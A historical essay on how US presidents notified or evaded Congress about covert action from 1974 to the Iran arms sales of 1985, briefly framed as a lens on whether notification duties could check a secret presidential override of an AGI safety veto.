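# Notifying Congress of Covert Action: The Evasion in Iran-Contra and What It Shows About Overriding an AGI Safety Veto

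## The legal duty to tell Congress about covert action, 1974 to 1980

Since 1974, US law has required presidents to tell members of Congress about covert action, and presidents have complied unevenly. In the best-known evasion, the Iran-Contra affair, the Reagan administration sold arms to Iran in 1985 and 1986 and told no committee for more than a year. These roughly fifty years of history are relevant to whether a duty to tell Congress would restrain a president who could secretly overrule a safety body for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. For AGI, the question is still hypothetical.

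A safety veto is the power of a body inside an AI project to stop a training run or deployment on safety grounds. An override is a decision by a higher authority, here usually the president, to go ahead despite the veto. As with covert action, almost nobody outside the executive branch could object to an override in a classified government project unless someone told them first.

Covert action is a government operation meant to influence events abroad while hiding the US role. Congress did not define it in statute until 1991. It includes propaganda, money for a foreign party, weapons for a rebel army and help for coup plotters, but not spying to collect information. The law requires a finding, the president's formal decision that a covert action is important to national security, before the operation can begin.

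### The Hughes-Ryan Amendment

For most of the Cold War, the law required neither a presidential finding nor a report to Congress for covert action. The CIA briefed small subcommittees of the armed services and appropriations committees, and some of their members preferred to hear little. Conner's *Intelligence Oversight* (1993) repeats the story that Senator Allen Ellender, a subcommittee chairman, avoided the details of the CIA's budget for fear of talking in his sleep. The Church Committee, a Senate investigation of 1975 and 1976, counted more than 900 major covert projects and several thousand smaller ones since 1961, and found that nobody outside the CIA had reviewed three-quarters of them. Snider, a former counsel to the committee, gives these figures in *The Agency and the Hill*, a history of the CIA's dealings with Congress.

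Covert action in Chile ended the arrangement. In 1970 President Nixon ordered the CIA to keep Salvador Allende, a Marxist who had narrowly won the popular vote, from becoming president. The Agency spent money on propaganda and on Allende's main rival. It also tried to arrange a military coup, a separate effort that Nixon set up in a personal meeting with Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence. Snider found no sign in the Agency's records that it told any of its subcommittees about either effort. Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, had somehow heard of an earlier propaganda campaign and, by Helms's account, threatened to expose on the Senate floor any attempt to upset the election, but Nixon still ordered further covert action after the vote.

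In April 1974 William Colby, the director of central intelligence, described the propaganda and political work to a House subcommittee in closed session, but told only its chairman about the coup plan. Michael Harrington, a Massachusetts congressman, used House rules to read the transcript and took its substance to the press. The story broke in the final stages of Watergate. Members introduced bills to abolish covert action or drastically curtail it, but in December 1974 Congress enacted a milder amendment by Senator Harold Hughes and Representative Leo Ryan.

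The Hughes-Ryan Amendment barred the CIA from spending money on operations in foreign countries, other than those "intended solely for obtaining necessary intelligence," until the president had found each operation important to national security and had reported its description and scope "in a timely fashion" to the appropriate committees of Congress. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980* (1980), a report on the bill that later replaced these terms, reprints the 1974 wording. Under an exception that officials would turn to in 1979, the requirements did not apply during a declared war or during military operations under the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on sending troops into hostilities without a declaration of war.

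The finding tied every approval to the president personally. Johnson writes in *National Security Intelligence in a Democratic Framework* that this ended presidential "plausible deniability." However, the amendment applied only to the CIA, did not define "timely," and did not require the president to report before an operation began.

In practice, notification went further than the statute required. Stansfield Turner, director of central intelligence under President Carter, agreed to tell the new intelligence committees as soon as possible after the president signed a finding, and then to brief the full committee with officials from the State Department or the Pentagon present. Daniel Inouye, the Senate committee's first chairman, wanted to be told "before irrevocable actions are taken," because objections would otherwise have little practical effect. By the late 1970s the committees expected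 prior notice, based on an understanding that either side could abandon.

The CIA complained that too many people had to be told about covert action. At first there were six "appropriate committees": armed services, appropriations and foreign affairs in each chamber. The Senate created its Select Committee on Intelligence in 1976 and the House its own in 1977, bringing the total to eight, though the Senate committee's 1980 report lists eight in one passage and seven in another. Frank Carlucci, Turner's deputy, told the House committee in 1978 that Hughes-Ryan had left the covert action capability "moribund." Part of the problem was that every minor operation needed a finding, which the committees eased by accepting general findings for routine, low-risk work. The fear of leaks was harder to resolve. At the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on H.R. 1013 and Other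 Proposals* (1987), Speaker Jim Wright recalled that the president had wanted a single repository for such secrets, and that Speaker Tip O'Neill had picked members for the House committee partly for their ability to keep quiet.

Conner reports that very few members or staff received information about covert action, and that commentators reached their alarming totals by counting everyone who could in theory have asked for it. A former staff director of the Foreign Relations Committee remembered oral and often cursory briefings for the chairman, the ranking member and one or two aides, none of whom could tell the others. "We were 'established eunuchs,'" the staff director said, in a remark Snider quotes. The fear of leaks did have some basis, because closed testimony on Chile had reached the newspapers in 1974, and testimony on Angola did so a year later.

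### Carter's silence on Iran

On November 4, 1979, Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran and took 66 Americans hostage. Six others escaped and hid in the homes of Canadian diplomats. The Carter administration planned two secret operations, one to bring out the six and one to free the hostages. Both fell under Hughes-Ryan because neither aimed at collecting intelligence, but officials briefed no committee on either operation until it was over.

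On November 15 Turner and Carlucci asked Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, whether providing documents to Delta Force soldiers entering Iran would require a finding. They wanted to consult the attorney general. Brzezinski answered that the president wanted nobody else to know of the planning, wondered why documents should need a finding, and ruled out consulting the attorney general for the time being. Two hours later Turner asked Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, whether the Pentagon planned to act under the War Powers Resolution. Brown had evidently given it little thought but believed so. Carlucci noted that this would eliminate "our legal problem with regard to Hughes-Ryan." In his record of the two conversations, nobody proposed telling a congressional committee. His memorandum is in a CIA file released in 2020, together with Twetten's *Recollections of Canadian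 Requests in 1979* (1988).

The next day a Canadian official told the CIA where the six were and offered help, on condition that the secret stay with the people in the room. Carlucci asked permission to tell the president as well. In January 1980 senior officials met at the White House to approve the escape. According to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*, Turner advised that the operation needed a finding, and David Aaron, who chaired the meeting, decided to tell the committees nothing until a leak could do little harm. Aaron acknowledged that this broke with the practice of informing them in advance. The Justice Department's representative agreed to the finding's terms.

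The finding was dated January 23. Carlucci appeared before a House intelligence subcommittee the same day to present several other findings, including an earlier one on Iran that the session never reached. On January 28 the six flew out of Tehran, disguised as a Hollywood film crew. CBS broadcast the story the next morning, before the House had been notified. Frederick Hitz, the CIA's legislative counsel, then rushed to brief Edward Boland, the House committee's chairman, before the State Department's noon press conference.

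Les Aspin, who chaired the subcommittee, reacted most strongly. Hitz had heard that Aspin thought the handling "outrageous, unlawful and totally without precedent," and went to see him. Aspin argued that Hughes-Ryan was plainly meant to require notice before the act, and that here every act had been complete before anyone told Congress. After reading the finding, he conceded that the case was not open and shut. The lack of trust bothered him more than the legal point, and he promised to look for an occasion to ambush the Agency. Hitz answered that the operation had put American and Canadian lives at risk, and that even in the best of circumstances Carter would probably have agreed to brief only the committee chairmen. In a memorandum to Turner, Hitz then warned that Aspin and a band of liberal allies could "harass us unmercifully." The administration's lawyers recognized that its silence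 had lost it goodwill, but Hitz's memoranda mention no fear of legal consequences.

Eight years later, executive officials cited the Canadian operation to argue against stricter rules. They told the Senate that Canada had made its help conditional on Congress not knowing, and David Boren and William Cohen, who led the Senate intelligence committee, asked for proof. In a letter from its director, William Webster, the CIA (1988) admitted that it had no record from the time. Two officers who had been in the room remembered the Canadian official asking that Congress stay uninformed, and two others did not. Twetten questioned another participant, who recalled no mention of Congress. Carlucci could not remember the meeting. There is good evidence that Canada demanded extreme secrecy, and the CIA may reasonably have read this as covering Congress. But only two of at least five participants remembered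 the specific condition that officials cited in 1988.

On the evening of April 23, the day before the hostage rescue mission, Carter met Robert Byrd, the Senate majority leader, and went over a bipartisan list of senators who should be told about such an operation. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, which draws on Carter's memoir, says the president had meant to tell Byrd everything at the end of the conversation but decided against it. Byrd learned that a rescue was imminent but not when. Carter planned to brief Byrd and the others the following night, once the team was in place to enter Tehran. Before the team got that far, mechanical failures left too few helicopters, and Carter's commanders called off the mission at a desert landing site. During the withdrawal, a helicopter struck a refueling aircraft, killing American servicemen. Carter reported formally to Congress on April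 26. The Reiss Center on Law and Security's *Report 19800426A* lists his stated legal authority as Article II of the Constitution and the stated purpose as "a humanitarian mission."

Turner wrote later that the committees "were not happy, but were understanding," and most members said afterward that they saw why nobody had told them. Birch Bayh, the Indiana Democrat who by then chaired the Senate committee, was an exception. He took the silence as a sign that the administration distrusted the committee. He said oversight had to function before it could function better, and suggested that in future the president tell a smaller group, so that "at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know."

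### The three tiers of the 1980 Act

Congress was already rewriting Hughes-Ryan by then. A bill of February 1980, part of a charter for all the intelligence agencies, would have required prior notice of significant operations, but only to the two intelligence committees instead of all eight committees. The administration welcomed having fewer committees to notify but at first resisted prior notice, asking to keep the words "in a timely fashion." The House committee met to discuss the subject two days after the CBS story. Its staff director told Hitz that Boland thought no president would consent to prior notice in every case.

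The committees that stood to lose their briefings did not fight publicly to keep them. In March the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted by voice to give up its right to review covert operations. The Texas Observer (1980) attacked the vote as "blind trust" in the president. That was a fair criticism of the vote but a less fair one of the eventual law, which preserved and strengthened two committees' right to review covert operations.

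In early May the Senate committee set the charter aside and kept the part on oversight. On May 6, less than two weeks after the failed rescue, it adopted a proposal by Inouye that allowed the president to notify eight members instead of the full committees. Sponsors could not cite the Iran operations in public because the CIA's role was still secret, but Snider treats them as the clear background to the proposal. The change became law on October 14, 1980, as section 407 of the U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1981* (1980). Section 407 is known as the Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980.

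The Act normally requires prior notice to both intelligence committees. The head of every agency involved in intelligence must keep them "fully and currently informed," including of "any significant anticipated intelligence activity," and a new sentence in Hughes-Ryan counts every CIA covert operation as such an activity. Congress took the phrase "fully and currently informed" from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which a joint committee had followed the nuclear program for about thirty years. The Senate committee expected to be notified at the time of the finding.

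Agencies owe this duty "to the extent consistent with" the constitutional authorities of the two branches, and with due regard for protecting classified information and intelligence sources. Before the bill became law, Congress left the constitutional qualification unchanged but narrowed the secrecy one. It added a subsection under which nobody may read the Act as permission to withhold information on the theory that telling the committees would itself be an unauthorized disclosure.

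If the president judges that "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" of the country make a smaller audience essential, the notice goes only to eight officeholders, later known as the Gang of Eight:

- the Speaker and the minority leader of the House
- the majority leader and the minority leader of the Senate
- the chair and the ranking minority member of the House intelligence committee
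- the chair and the ranking minority member of the Senate intelligence committee

The Senate committee called these "rare" cases, in which consultation with the eight would protect secrecy and "share the President's burden" on hard decisions. The president alone judges whether the circumstances are extraordinary. The text does not say when the other committee members will be told. Senator Walter Huddleston, who managed the bill on the floor, told the Senate that the eight would decide when to tell them and that the committees would write procedures for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, published in 2013, found nothing in the committees' rules that appeared to set such procedures.

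The last tier covers operations for which the president gave no prior notice to anyone. The president must then "fully inform" the intelligence committees in a timely fashion and state the reasons for not telling them beforehand. This explanation must go to both full committees, not only to the eight leaders. The two qualifications on the ordinary duty do not apply, and the Senate committee meant the rule to cover covert operations by any agency, not just the CIA. It wanted the statement of reasons so that it could judge whether the president's grounds were good and whether the law needed changing.

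Colby gave the Senate committee an example of a case that would justify acting without telling it first. A cable arrives in the middle of the night, offering a chance to do something of vast importance, and the reply has to go out within three hours. Colby thought it would be a mistake to hold the reply until someone could reach the committee. Lack of time doesn't explain the silence about either of Carter's operations. The administration had known about the six Americans for more than two months before it brought them out, and it had started planning the hostage rescue the previous November. It didn't tell Congress because it feared disclosure, and the option of telling only eight members already addressed that fear.

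The text does not limit the last tier to emergencies like Colby's. Daniel Silver, the CIA's general counsel, told the Senate committee while it was drafting the bill that in highly unusual cases the president could rely on constitutional authority and "not give prior notice to anyone in the Congress." Many members disagreed. They thought the qualifying words only acknowledged that each branch has powers no statute can take away, and Boland said the Act left the Constitution unchanged. Wright later insisted that "limit" had never meant "exclude." But Congress did not contest Silver's claim in the text. It wrote a rule for what should happen if a president acted on that claim and left "timely" undefined, and the word's meaning became the main subject of a long dispute after Iran-Contra.

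The redrafting also weakened the link between notice and funding. Under the 1974 wording, the CIA could not spend money on a covert action until the president had made a finding and reported it, though a report after the fact could apparently count as timely. The 1980 Act kept the finding as a condition of spending but dropped the report. It moved the duty to notify to the National Security Act, in a section that sets no penalty for failing to notify, including loss of funds. The Senate committee wrote in its report that Congress had the power to make prior notice a condition of spending. The committee relied instead on what it described as a practical relationship of comity with the executive branch, and noted that it had not needed a subpoena since 1976.

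### Notice without approval

Notice under the Act gives Congress no veto, however early it comes. The duty to inform the committees "shall not require approval" as a condition for starting an operation. The provision goes back to Howard Baker, a Republican senator from Tennessee. During the 1976 debate on creating the Senate committee, he asked for language making clear that the new body would have a right to prior consultation but not to prior consent. The Congressional Research Service also credits him with the provision's inclusion in the 1980 law. The Senate committee applied the same rule to the eight leaders. Representative Matt McHugh, who presided at the 1987 House hearing, assumed that members of both parties would have objected strongly to the Iran arms sales if Reagan had told them, but said their objections would have been "advisory only."

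Advice from Congress can still affect covert action if the executive is willing to listen. Turner testified in February 1980 that the committees' reviews of findings had changed how the CIA carried them out, and that the effect had been "absolutely" beneficial. He had reason to flatter the senators, because the administration was then bargaining with them over the bill. But Colby, who no longer held office, made much the same point, saying that early discussion lets an administration sense the reaction in Congress and avoid a loud repudiation later. In 2009 Peter Hoekstra, then the ranking Republican on the House committee, dismissed colleagues' claims that they had been powerless after a briefing, and recalled complaining to President George W. Bush and getting a policy changed.

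Members have more leverage through funding, though it works slowly. The CIA pays for the early stages of most covert actions from its Reserve for Contingencies, so it can start an operation without asking Congress for more money. It generally has to ask Congress to refill the reserve each year, and members who dislike an operation can then press their committees to refuse. If only the eight know about the operation, they must first tell the other committee members why they want to refuse. An operation that is cheap or over within weeks can finish before the next request.

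Congress can also pass a law barring spending on a particular operation or country. That takes a majority in each chamber and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Most members do not know what they would be voting to stop.

The remaining course is to go public, and the Senate resolution that created the intelligence committee sets out a lawful way to do so. Any committee member may ask for a vote on disclosure, and the committee must hold it within five days. If the committee votes to release classified information that the executive branch wants kept secret, it notifies the president, who has five days to object in writing and certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs the public's interest in knowing. After an objection, the committee can only refer the question to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and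 has until its ninth day in session to finish. The whole procedure can take three weeks or more, while in January 1980 the six diplomats flew out of Tehran five days after the finding on them.

A senator who skips the procedure and talks to a reporter faces an investigation by the Senate's ethics committee, which can recommend censure, removal from committee membership or expulsion.

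## Angola in 1975 and Nicaragua's harbours in 1984

Within a year of passing the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, the Senate voted to end a covert action that the CIA had reported under it. The operation was in Angola, a Portuguese colony due to become independent on November 11, 1975. Three movements were fighting to rule the country. The Soviet Union and Cuba supported the communist MPLA. The United States paid a small subsidy to the FNLA and, from the summer of 1975, also aided UNITA, which was receiving arms and men from South Africa.

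Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, worried that Watergate and the withdrawal from Vietnam had damaged American credibility, and he wanted to counter the Soviet Union in Angola, though he had never thought Africa mattered much to the balance of power. Colby, still director of central intelligence, feared a backlash against the CIA, which Congress was already investigating. Nathaniel Davis, the assistant secretary of state for Africa, thought the plan would fail. Kissinger overruled both of them, and Davis resigned. US aid rose from $300,000 a year to $14 million, according to the *Clark Amendment article*, an academic history on Brooklyn College's website.

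### What the committees heard about Angola

President Ford signed the finding in July, and the CIA briefed the six committees then entitled to reports. On July 23 Pat Holt, the chief of staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, telephoned the State Department to say that the CIA had briefed some of the committee's members and to ask for a senior official to explain the policy. Robert Ingersoll, the deputy secretary of state, agreed to testify. The under secretary for political affairs wrote in a memorandum on the call (State Department, *SFRC*, 1975) that he was still checking with Colby to find out what the CIA had told the senators.

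On July 28 Ingersoll met the committee's Africa subcommittee in closed session for an hour and three-quarters. The chairman, Dick Clark, a first-term Democrat from Iowa, stayed throughout, and four other senators came for part of it, Ingersoll (1975) reported in *SFRC Subcommittee Hearing on Angola*, a cable to Kissinger. The 1974 law had so far done what its sponsors wanted, because within weeks of the finding a senator with responsibility for the region knew of the operation and could question the officials behind it. But Colby had implied to Congress that the operation would soon be over.

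Clark, a former political science professor, went to southern Africa in August to see for himself. Most State Department officials there would not help him, and the CIA's station chief in Angola coached members of the FNLA and UNITA on how to avoid his questions. Other CIA officers feared a scandal would hurt the Agency, so they gave his party detailed information and helped arrange a meeting with the FNLA's leader. Clark learned how heavily South Africa was supporting UNITA and became concerned that the United States had aligned itself with the apartheid government.

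In September the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* reported on the outside powers' covert involvement and on South Africa's aid. Colby publicly denied that the United States was directly supplying weapons to the Angolan groups. In November he told the Foreign Relations Committee in closed session that the United States was supplying arms, in some cases through other governments. According to Snider, the *New York Times* had the testimony the next day.

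The operation ran out of money the same month, and the administration had to ask Congress for more. William Nelson, a senior CIA official, told the Foreign Relations Committee that the program had grown to $32 million. Edward Mulcahy, Davis's successor at the State Department, arrived late and, not having heard Nelson, testified that the level of US involvement had not changed since 1974. The committee then unanimously approved Clark's amendment barring covert aid to Angola. Most members still thought Clark's foreign policy views rather radical, and the *Clark Amendment article* attributes their votes mainly to disgust at Mulcahy's testimony.

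### The votes that cut off the money

Clark had attached his amendment to the foreign aid bill, which would not reach the Senate floor until January. John Tunney, a California Democrat facing re-election, asked John McClellan, the chairman of the Appropriations Committee, how much the defense budget contained for Angola. By custom, only senior members of two committees could see that figure, and McClellan refused to tell him. Tunney then moved to amend the Pentagon's annual spending bill, which was already pending in the Senate and which Ford could hardly veto.

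Kissinger met nearly two dozen senators for four hours and pleaded for the operation, but rejected their demand for a timetable to end it. On December 17 the Senate debated the amendment in a rare secret session. Tunney had proposed cutting $33 million from the defense budget, his estimate of what the CIA had already spent. Jacob Javits, a New York Republican, objected that officials could still find money for Angola elsewhere in the government, and he replaced the cut with a ban on funds for the operation.

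The Senate adopted the Tunney Amendment on December 19 by 54 to 22, as Voteview's *Key Vote 94th Congress > Senate > Vote 611* records. The day before, it had rejected, by 26 to 72, a weaker version from the Republican whip, Robert Griffin, that would only have kept American forces out of the fighting unless Congress authorized it. Voteview also lists a motion to set Tunney's amendment aside, which failed by 21 to 58. The House followed, despite Ford's complaint that Congress lacked "guts," and he signed the spending bill on February 9, 1976. The Tunney Amendment applied only to that year's defense money, but Congress soon made the ban permanent with the Clark Amendment. Snider, who treats the two amendments as one measure, says this was the first time Congress had ended a covert action by denying it money.

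### Did the check work?

The votes came about five months after the finding. Critics of American intervention count them as a rare success for Congress, and one such critic, William Blum, credited Congress with "a direct and pivotal influence upon American foreign policy" (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2016). The Ford administration had followed the law on notice. Congress then used a power the Constitution plainly gives it, by recorded vote, on a program whose outlines the public knew.

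Kissinger gave the opposite account. He told Clark's subcommittee in early 1976 that his policy had been effective until Congress took away the flexibility it needed. On this view, a president who obeyed Hughes-Ryan lost a lawful operation because members of Congress and newspapers exposed it. Time thought the administration's case for aid made some sense, since Zaire and Zambia had asked the United States to act. It also thought the vote had weakened the American position in the world, but it called Angola "scarcely a crucial zone of U.S. interest." Kissinger's claim that the policy had been effective is weak militarily, because the forces he supported were collapsing before Congress acted.

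His complaint about leaks is stronger, though it explains only part of what happened. Someone did pass closed testimony to a reporter overnight. But by then the press had been writing about the operation for two months, and Clark had discovered the South African connection by traveling to the region. The committee turned against the program when two officials gave it contradictory accounts, and the program needed new money, which gave the senators something to vote on. *Tip Toeing Through the Tulips with Congress*, a study of covert attempts at regime change, including Angola's, argues that congressional attention restrains presidents independently of written rules. Angola fits that argument fairly well. The July briefings gave Clark an opening, but he needed several months of his own work to learn what the program involved.

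In late 1978 the Senate intelligence committee reopened the matter after John Stockwell, a former CIA officer, published allegations about it. Its draft report accused the CIA of "misinforming and misleading the Congress," and Turner complained to Bayh that the oversight relationship had broken down. By then political opinion had moved against Clark. Tunney had lost his seat in 1976, and Clark lost his in 1978 to an opponent who made the amendment a campaign issue.

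Congress repealed the Clark Amendment in 1985. Only 34 senators voted against repeal, according to The Intercept (2021), and the House vote was 236 to 185, according to Voteview. That November, President Reagan signed a finding for non-lethal aid to UNITA, and the White House insisted on telling only the Gang of Eight. In March 1986 he approved lethal aid, and this time the CIA briefed both full intelligence committees. Lee Hamilton, who chaired the House committee, objected publicly that covert action should support a policy the public already understood, not change policy in secret. He proposed barring the aid until Congress had debated it openly, but the House rejected this, 229 to 186. The administration reported the Angola program to Congress in the same winter that Reagan hid his findings on Iran, and it successfully defended the program.

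### A sentence about mines

The committees had known about the CIA's program in Nicaragua from the start. Reagan's finding of December 1981 authorized paramilitary training for exiles opposed to the Sandinista government, and officials briefed both committees on it. The Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight Iran Contra Affair* (2022) says that the administration bypassed Congress at the start of the operation, but Snider, who draws on the CIA's records, writes that the briefings took place and that William Casey, Reagan's director of central intelligence, promised to report every two months. Members doubted what they heard, and in December 1982 Congress passed the first Boland Amendment, which barred aid meant to overthrow the Sandinistas.

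In 1983 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence went further than the law required by refusing to approve more money until the president signed a new finding with clearer objectives. Casey brought a draft on August 3, senators told him it was too broad, and the administration revised it before Reagan signed. The committee's *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (1984) credits this consultation with producing a strong majority for the program. Under the new finding, CIA personnel would not take part in paramilitary operations themselves. Congress then allowed the program $24 million for the year and barred the CIA from adding money from its contingency reserve.

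A few months later the administration, doubting that Congress would keep funding the campaign, told the CIA to intensify it. The Agency began mining Nicaraguan harbors in early January 1984. A CIA-leased ship with Americans aboard passed mines to speedboats, and Latin Americans from outside Nicaragua who worked for the Agency laid them. The Levin Center counts nine vessels damaged in three ports, while The Washington Post reported at the time that the mines had damaged eight ships from five nations. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the State Department had explicitly approved the mining and that, by some accounts, Reagan had too.

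The CIA told the House intelligence committee about the mining on January 31. Neither the Senate committee's report nor the press account of the briefings describes what House members heard, so it is unclear whether they learned of the American role. Rob Simmons, the Senate committee's staff director, had noticed that Casey wanted to draw the whole $24 million, and around January 23 he told the CIA's liaison officer that members would want to see Casey. The CIA put the briefing off until the end of February, then tried to postpone it again because George Shultz, the secretary of state, was unavailable. Simmons refused, but Casey telephoned the committee's chairman, Barry Goldwater, who agreed to March 8. In April a CIA spokesman told a reporter that the committee had caused the delay, then called back the next day to say that Simmons was "100 percent correct." Gwertzman (1984) reported the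 story in the *New York Times*.

On March 8 the senators spent most of the two-hour meeting complaining that the administration had just bypassed them and asked the Appropriations Committee for $21 million more for the contras. Shultz apologized. Casey mentioned the mines in a single sentence, listing them among the rebels' accomplishments and saying they were in three harbors. The senators had heard in 1983 that the contras were learning to lay mines, and they assumed the contras had laid these. Casey came back on March 13, gave no further details on the mining, and won their support for the money.

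The discovery began when Senator Claiborne Pell, who was not on the committee but was disturbed by reports of damaged ships, asked it for information. Its minority staff director passed the request to the CIA, which answered in a March 30 letter that mentioned "unilaterally controlled Latino assets." Simmons had worked for the CIA for ten years and knew this phrase meant the United States was directing the men who laid the mines. The staff obtained a full briefing on April 2. On April 5 the Senate passed the $21 million, and on April 6 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the CIA was behind the mining.

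### Goldwater's letter and Casey's defense

Goldwater, a conservative Republican from Arizona, supported the war in Nicaragua and had never pressed the CIA for secrets. Conner quotes him as saying, shortly before he became chairman in 1981, that there was much he "would just as soon not know." The article still surprised him. He wrote to Casey that he was "pissed off," that the mining was "an act of war" and that this was "no way to run a railroad." He had defended the program on the Senate floor for almost two weeks without knowing what it involved, and then had to apologize to his colleagues.

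In a closed session on April 10, Casey gave most of the Senate its first proper account of the mining. The Senate voted 84 to 12 for a nonbinding resolution that no money should go to mining Nicaraguan waters. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar nonbinding resolution by 23 to 1, according to *U.S. 'right' to mine ports*, a newspaper report in Papers Past.

Casey told CIA employees on April 12 that the Agency had complied with the letter and the spirit of the law on briefing Congress. He pointed out that he had mentioned the mining at two committee meetings and had briefed one member separately. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, reportedly told an audience at the Naval Academy that the committees had received "every important detail."

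Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the committee's Democratic vice chairman, announced on April 15 that he would resign the post in protest. He had helped write the 1980 Act, and he argued that a briefing two months after the mining began was neither full nor current nor prior. He said that an operation important enough for the president's approval was important enough for the committee to hear about beforehand. Goldwater asked him to reconsider. On April 26 Casey met the committee, "apologize[d] profoundly," and agreed that it had not received adequate and timely information. Moynihan withdrew his resignation. One Republican member, Jake Garn, never accepted that Casey had failed to notify the committee.

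The legal dispute was about the phrase "any significant anticipated intelligence activity." The 1980 Act counted each new covert operation as such an activity, but did not say when a new step within an existing operation also counted. Casey could treat the mining as part of a program he had already reported. That argument was hard to defend because the 1983 finding had ruled out a direct role for CIA personnel, and the mining had given them one. The Senate committee noted that the Act's exceptions, the constitutional qualification and the Gang of Eight option, played no part in the controversy.

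The administration lost the most support in the committee, where support mattered most to it. The committee had backed the redefined program almost unanimously in the fall of 1983, but its members split eight to seven in June 1984 when the Senate voted on a proposal to end paramilitary support. The spending bill of April 5 would have withheld $14 million of the $21 million until the CIA met its duty to notify, partly restoring the link between notice and money that the 1980 Act had cut. But the House would not agree to any of the money, and in July the Senate gave it up. In October Congress cut off the contras' funding altogether.

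### The Casey agreements

On June 6, 1984, Casey signed a written agreement with Goldwater and Moynihan, with Reagan's approval. It set out the papers the Senate committee would receive whenever the president signed a finding and the subjects that officials would cover in the briefing. It also settled the question that the mining had raised. A step within an existing program would now need its own notice if it was significant because of any of these factors:

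- its political sensitivity
- its potential for adverse consequences
- its effect on the scope of the program
- the involvement of US personnel
- approval by the president, or by someone senior to the officials who approved routine steps

The mining would have met almost all the criteria for notice. *The Barr/Cheney/Bush Turning Point for CIA Notifications to the Senate* (Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi, 2019) quotes the requirement that notice reach the committee "as soon as practicable and prior to implementation of the actual activity." The committee would tell Casey which kinds of activity it wanted to hear about in each program, and he would also look for such activities himself. It would receive regular reports and a full annual briefing on every covert action under way. The first annual briefing took place that September. Before the end of the year, delays threatened to let operations begin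 before the committee heard of them, and Casey agreed to fixed time limits.

In June 1986 the two sides reviewed the agreement. David Durenberger and Patrick Leahy, who now led the committee, agreed with Casey that it seemed to be working well. They added a requirement that notices mention "any instance in which substantial nonroutine support" had been provided. Five months earlier Reagan had signed the last of his findings on the arms sales to Iran. Casey knew that the CIA was helping with the sales.

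The agreement could not reveal the Iran operation because it depended on the CIA to report. Casey had promised to do so, but the president had ordered that the committees not be told, and the agreement gave the senators no source of information outside the executive branch. Any briefing on all current operations would have had to omit Iran or defy Reagan's order. The NSC staff, which ran the operation, had not signed the agreement. Casey's conduct in an openly debated program had also been a warning. In March 1986, after a year of discussion with both committees, Reagan approved sending Stinger anti-aircraft missiles to the Afghan resistance. Casey told only the committees' leaders and staff directors, two days after the decision.

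A favorable review by the committee was therefore weak evidence that the agreement was working. As Moynihan had said at an earlier hearing, "we cannot know what we are not told." The committee could check the quality of the notices it received, but it had no way to tell how many it had not received.

### Formal and informative notice

In April 1984 the CIA announced that the mining of Nicaragua's harbours had come up in eleven congressional briefings that year. But the chairman of the Senate intelligence committee had argued for the program on the floor without knowing that Americans were running the mining.

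Formal notice lets an official later say that Congress was told. Informative notice gives members the facts that would change their judgment, early enough for them to object. Casey's sentence about the mining left out all of those facts: that the CIA directed it, that Americans were on the ship, and that it could damage other countries' vessels. The first briefings on Angola were prompt and disclosed a real operation, but they left senators believing it would soon be over, and the senators learned its true size only when the money ran out.

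The difference is hard to write into a statute, because a misleading sentence can be accurate word for word. The 1984 agreement went about as far as a text could by listing the features that made a step worth reporting. Even so, the people who best understood the CIA's answers already knew the subject. Clark had been to Africa, and Simmons had learned the Agency's vocabulary while working there.

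## The arms sales to Iran, 1985 and 1986

No member of Congress received notice, formal or informative, of the arms sales to Iran. Reagan directed that nobody tell Congress, and his staff kept the sales secret from August 1985 until a Lebanese magazine revealed them in November 1986. Each chamber then set up a special committee to investigate, and the two committees published a joint report, *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987). The Tower Commission, a three-member board that Reagan appointed, and Lawrence Walsh, an independent counsel with the power to prosecute, investigated many of the same events.

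The sales began as an attempt to free hostages. Between March 1984 and June 1985, kidnappers in Lebanon seized seven Americans, including William Buckley, the CIA's station chief in Beirut. According to the chronology in the abridged report of the Congressional Committees (1988), some of the kidnappers had relatives among 17 men whom Kuwait had imprisoned for bombing the American and French embassies there. The kidnappers also had ties to Iran, which had been at war with Iraq since 1980 and wanted weapons. Selling weapons to Iran would contradict several American policies. The United States had an arms embargo on Iran, classed it as a supporter of terrorism, and since December 1983 had been urging other governments not to arm it. The administration had also pledged not to bargain with terrorists.

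### An approval by telephone

In July 1985 David Kimche, the director general of Israel's foreign ministry, told McFarlane that officials in Iran wanted to open political talks with the United States. The go-between was Manucher Ghorbanifar, an Iranian who had offered the previous November to arrange the hostages' release for a price. On August 6 McFarlane presented a proposal to Reagan, Vice President George Bush, Shultz, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, and White House Chief of Staff Donald Regan. Israel would sell Iran 100 American-made TOW anti-tank missiles, and Iran would secure the release of four hostages. Shultz and Weinberger opposed the idea, and Reagan announced no decision. Several days later he telephoned McFarlane and approved the sale, with the understanding that the United States would replace Israel's missiles.

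The committees wrote that Reagan made this decision "so casually that it was not written down," and that nobody told Shultz or Weinberger of it at the time. The phrase appears in a White House lawyer's notes on the draft report, in the Reagan Library's *Iran/Arms Transaction* file. Reagan first told the Tower Commission that he had authorized the sale, and later that he could not remember either way. The commission concluded that he had "most likely" approved it in advance, and the committees agreed. Israel said it had refused to ship anything without clear and binding American consent, which supports that conclusion. *Encyclopaedia Iranica* quotes a line from Reagan's diary for August 23, "now we must wait."

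Israel delivered 96 TOWs on August 20 and 408 more in mid-September. The kidnappers then released one man, the Reverend Benjamin Weir.

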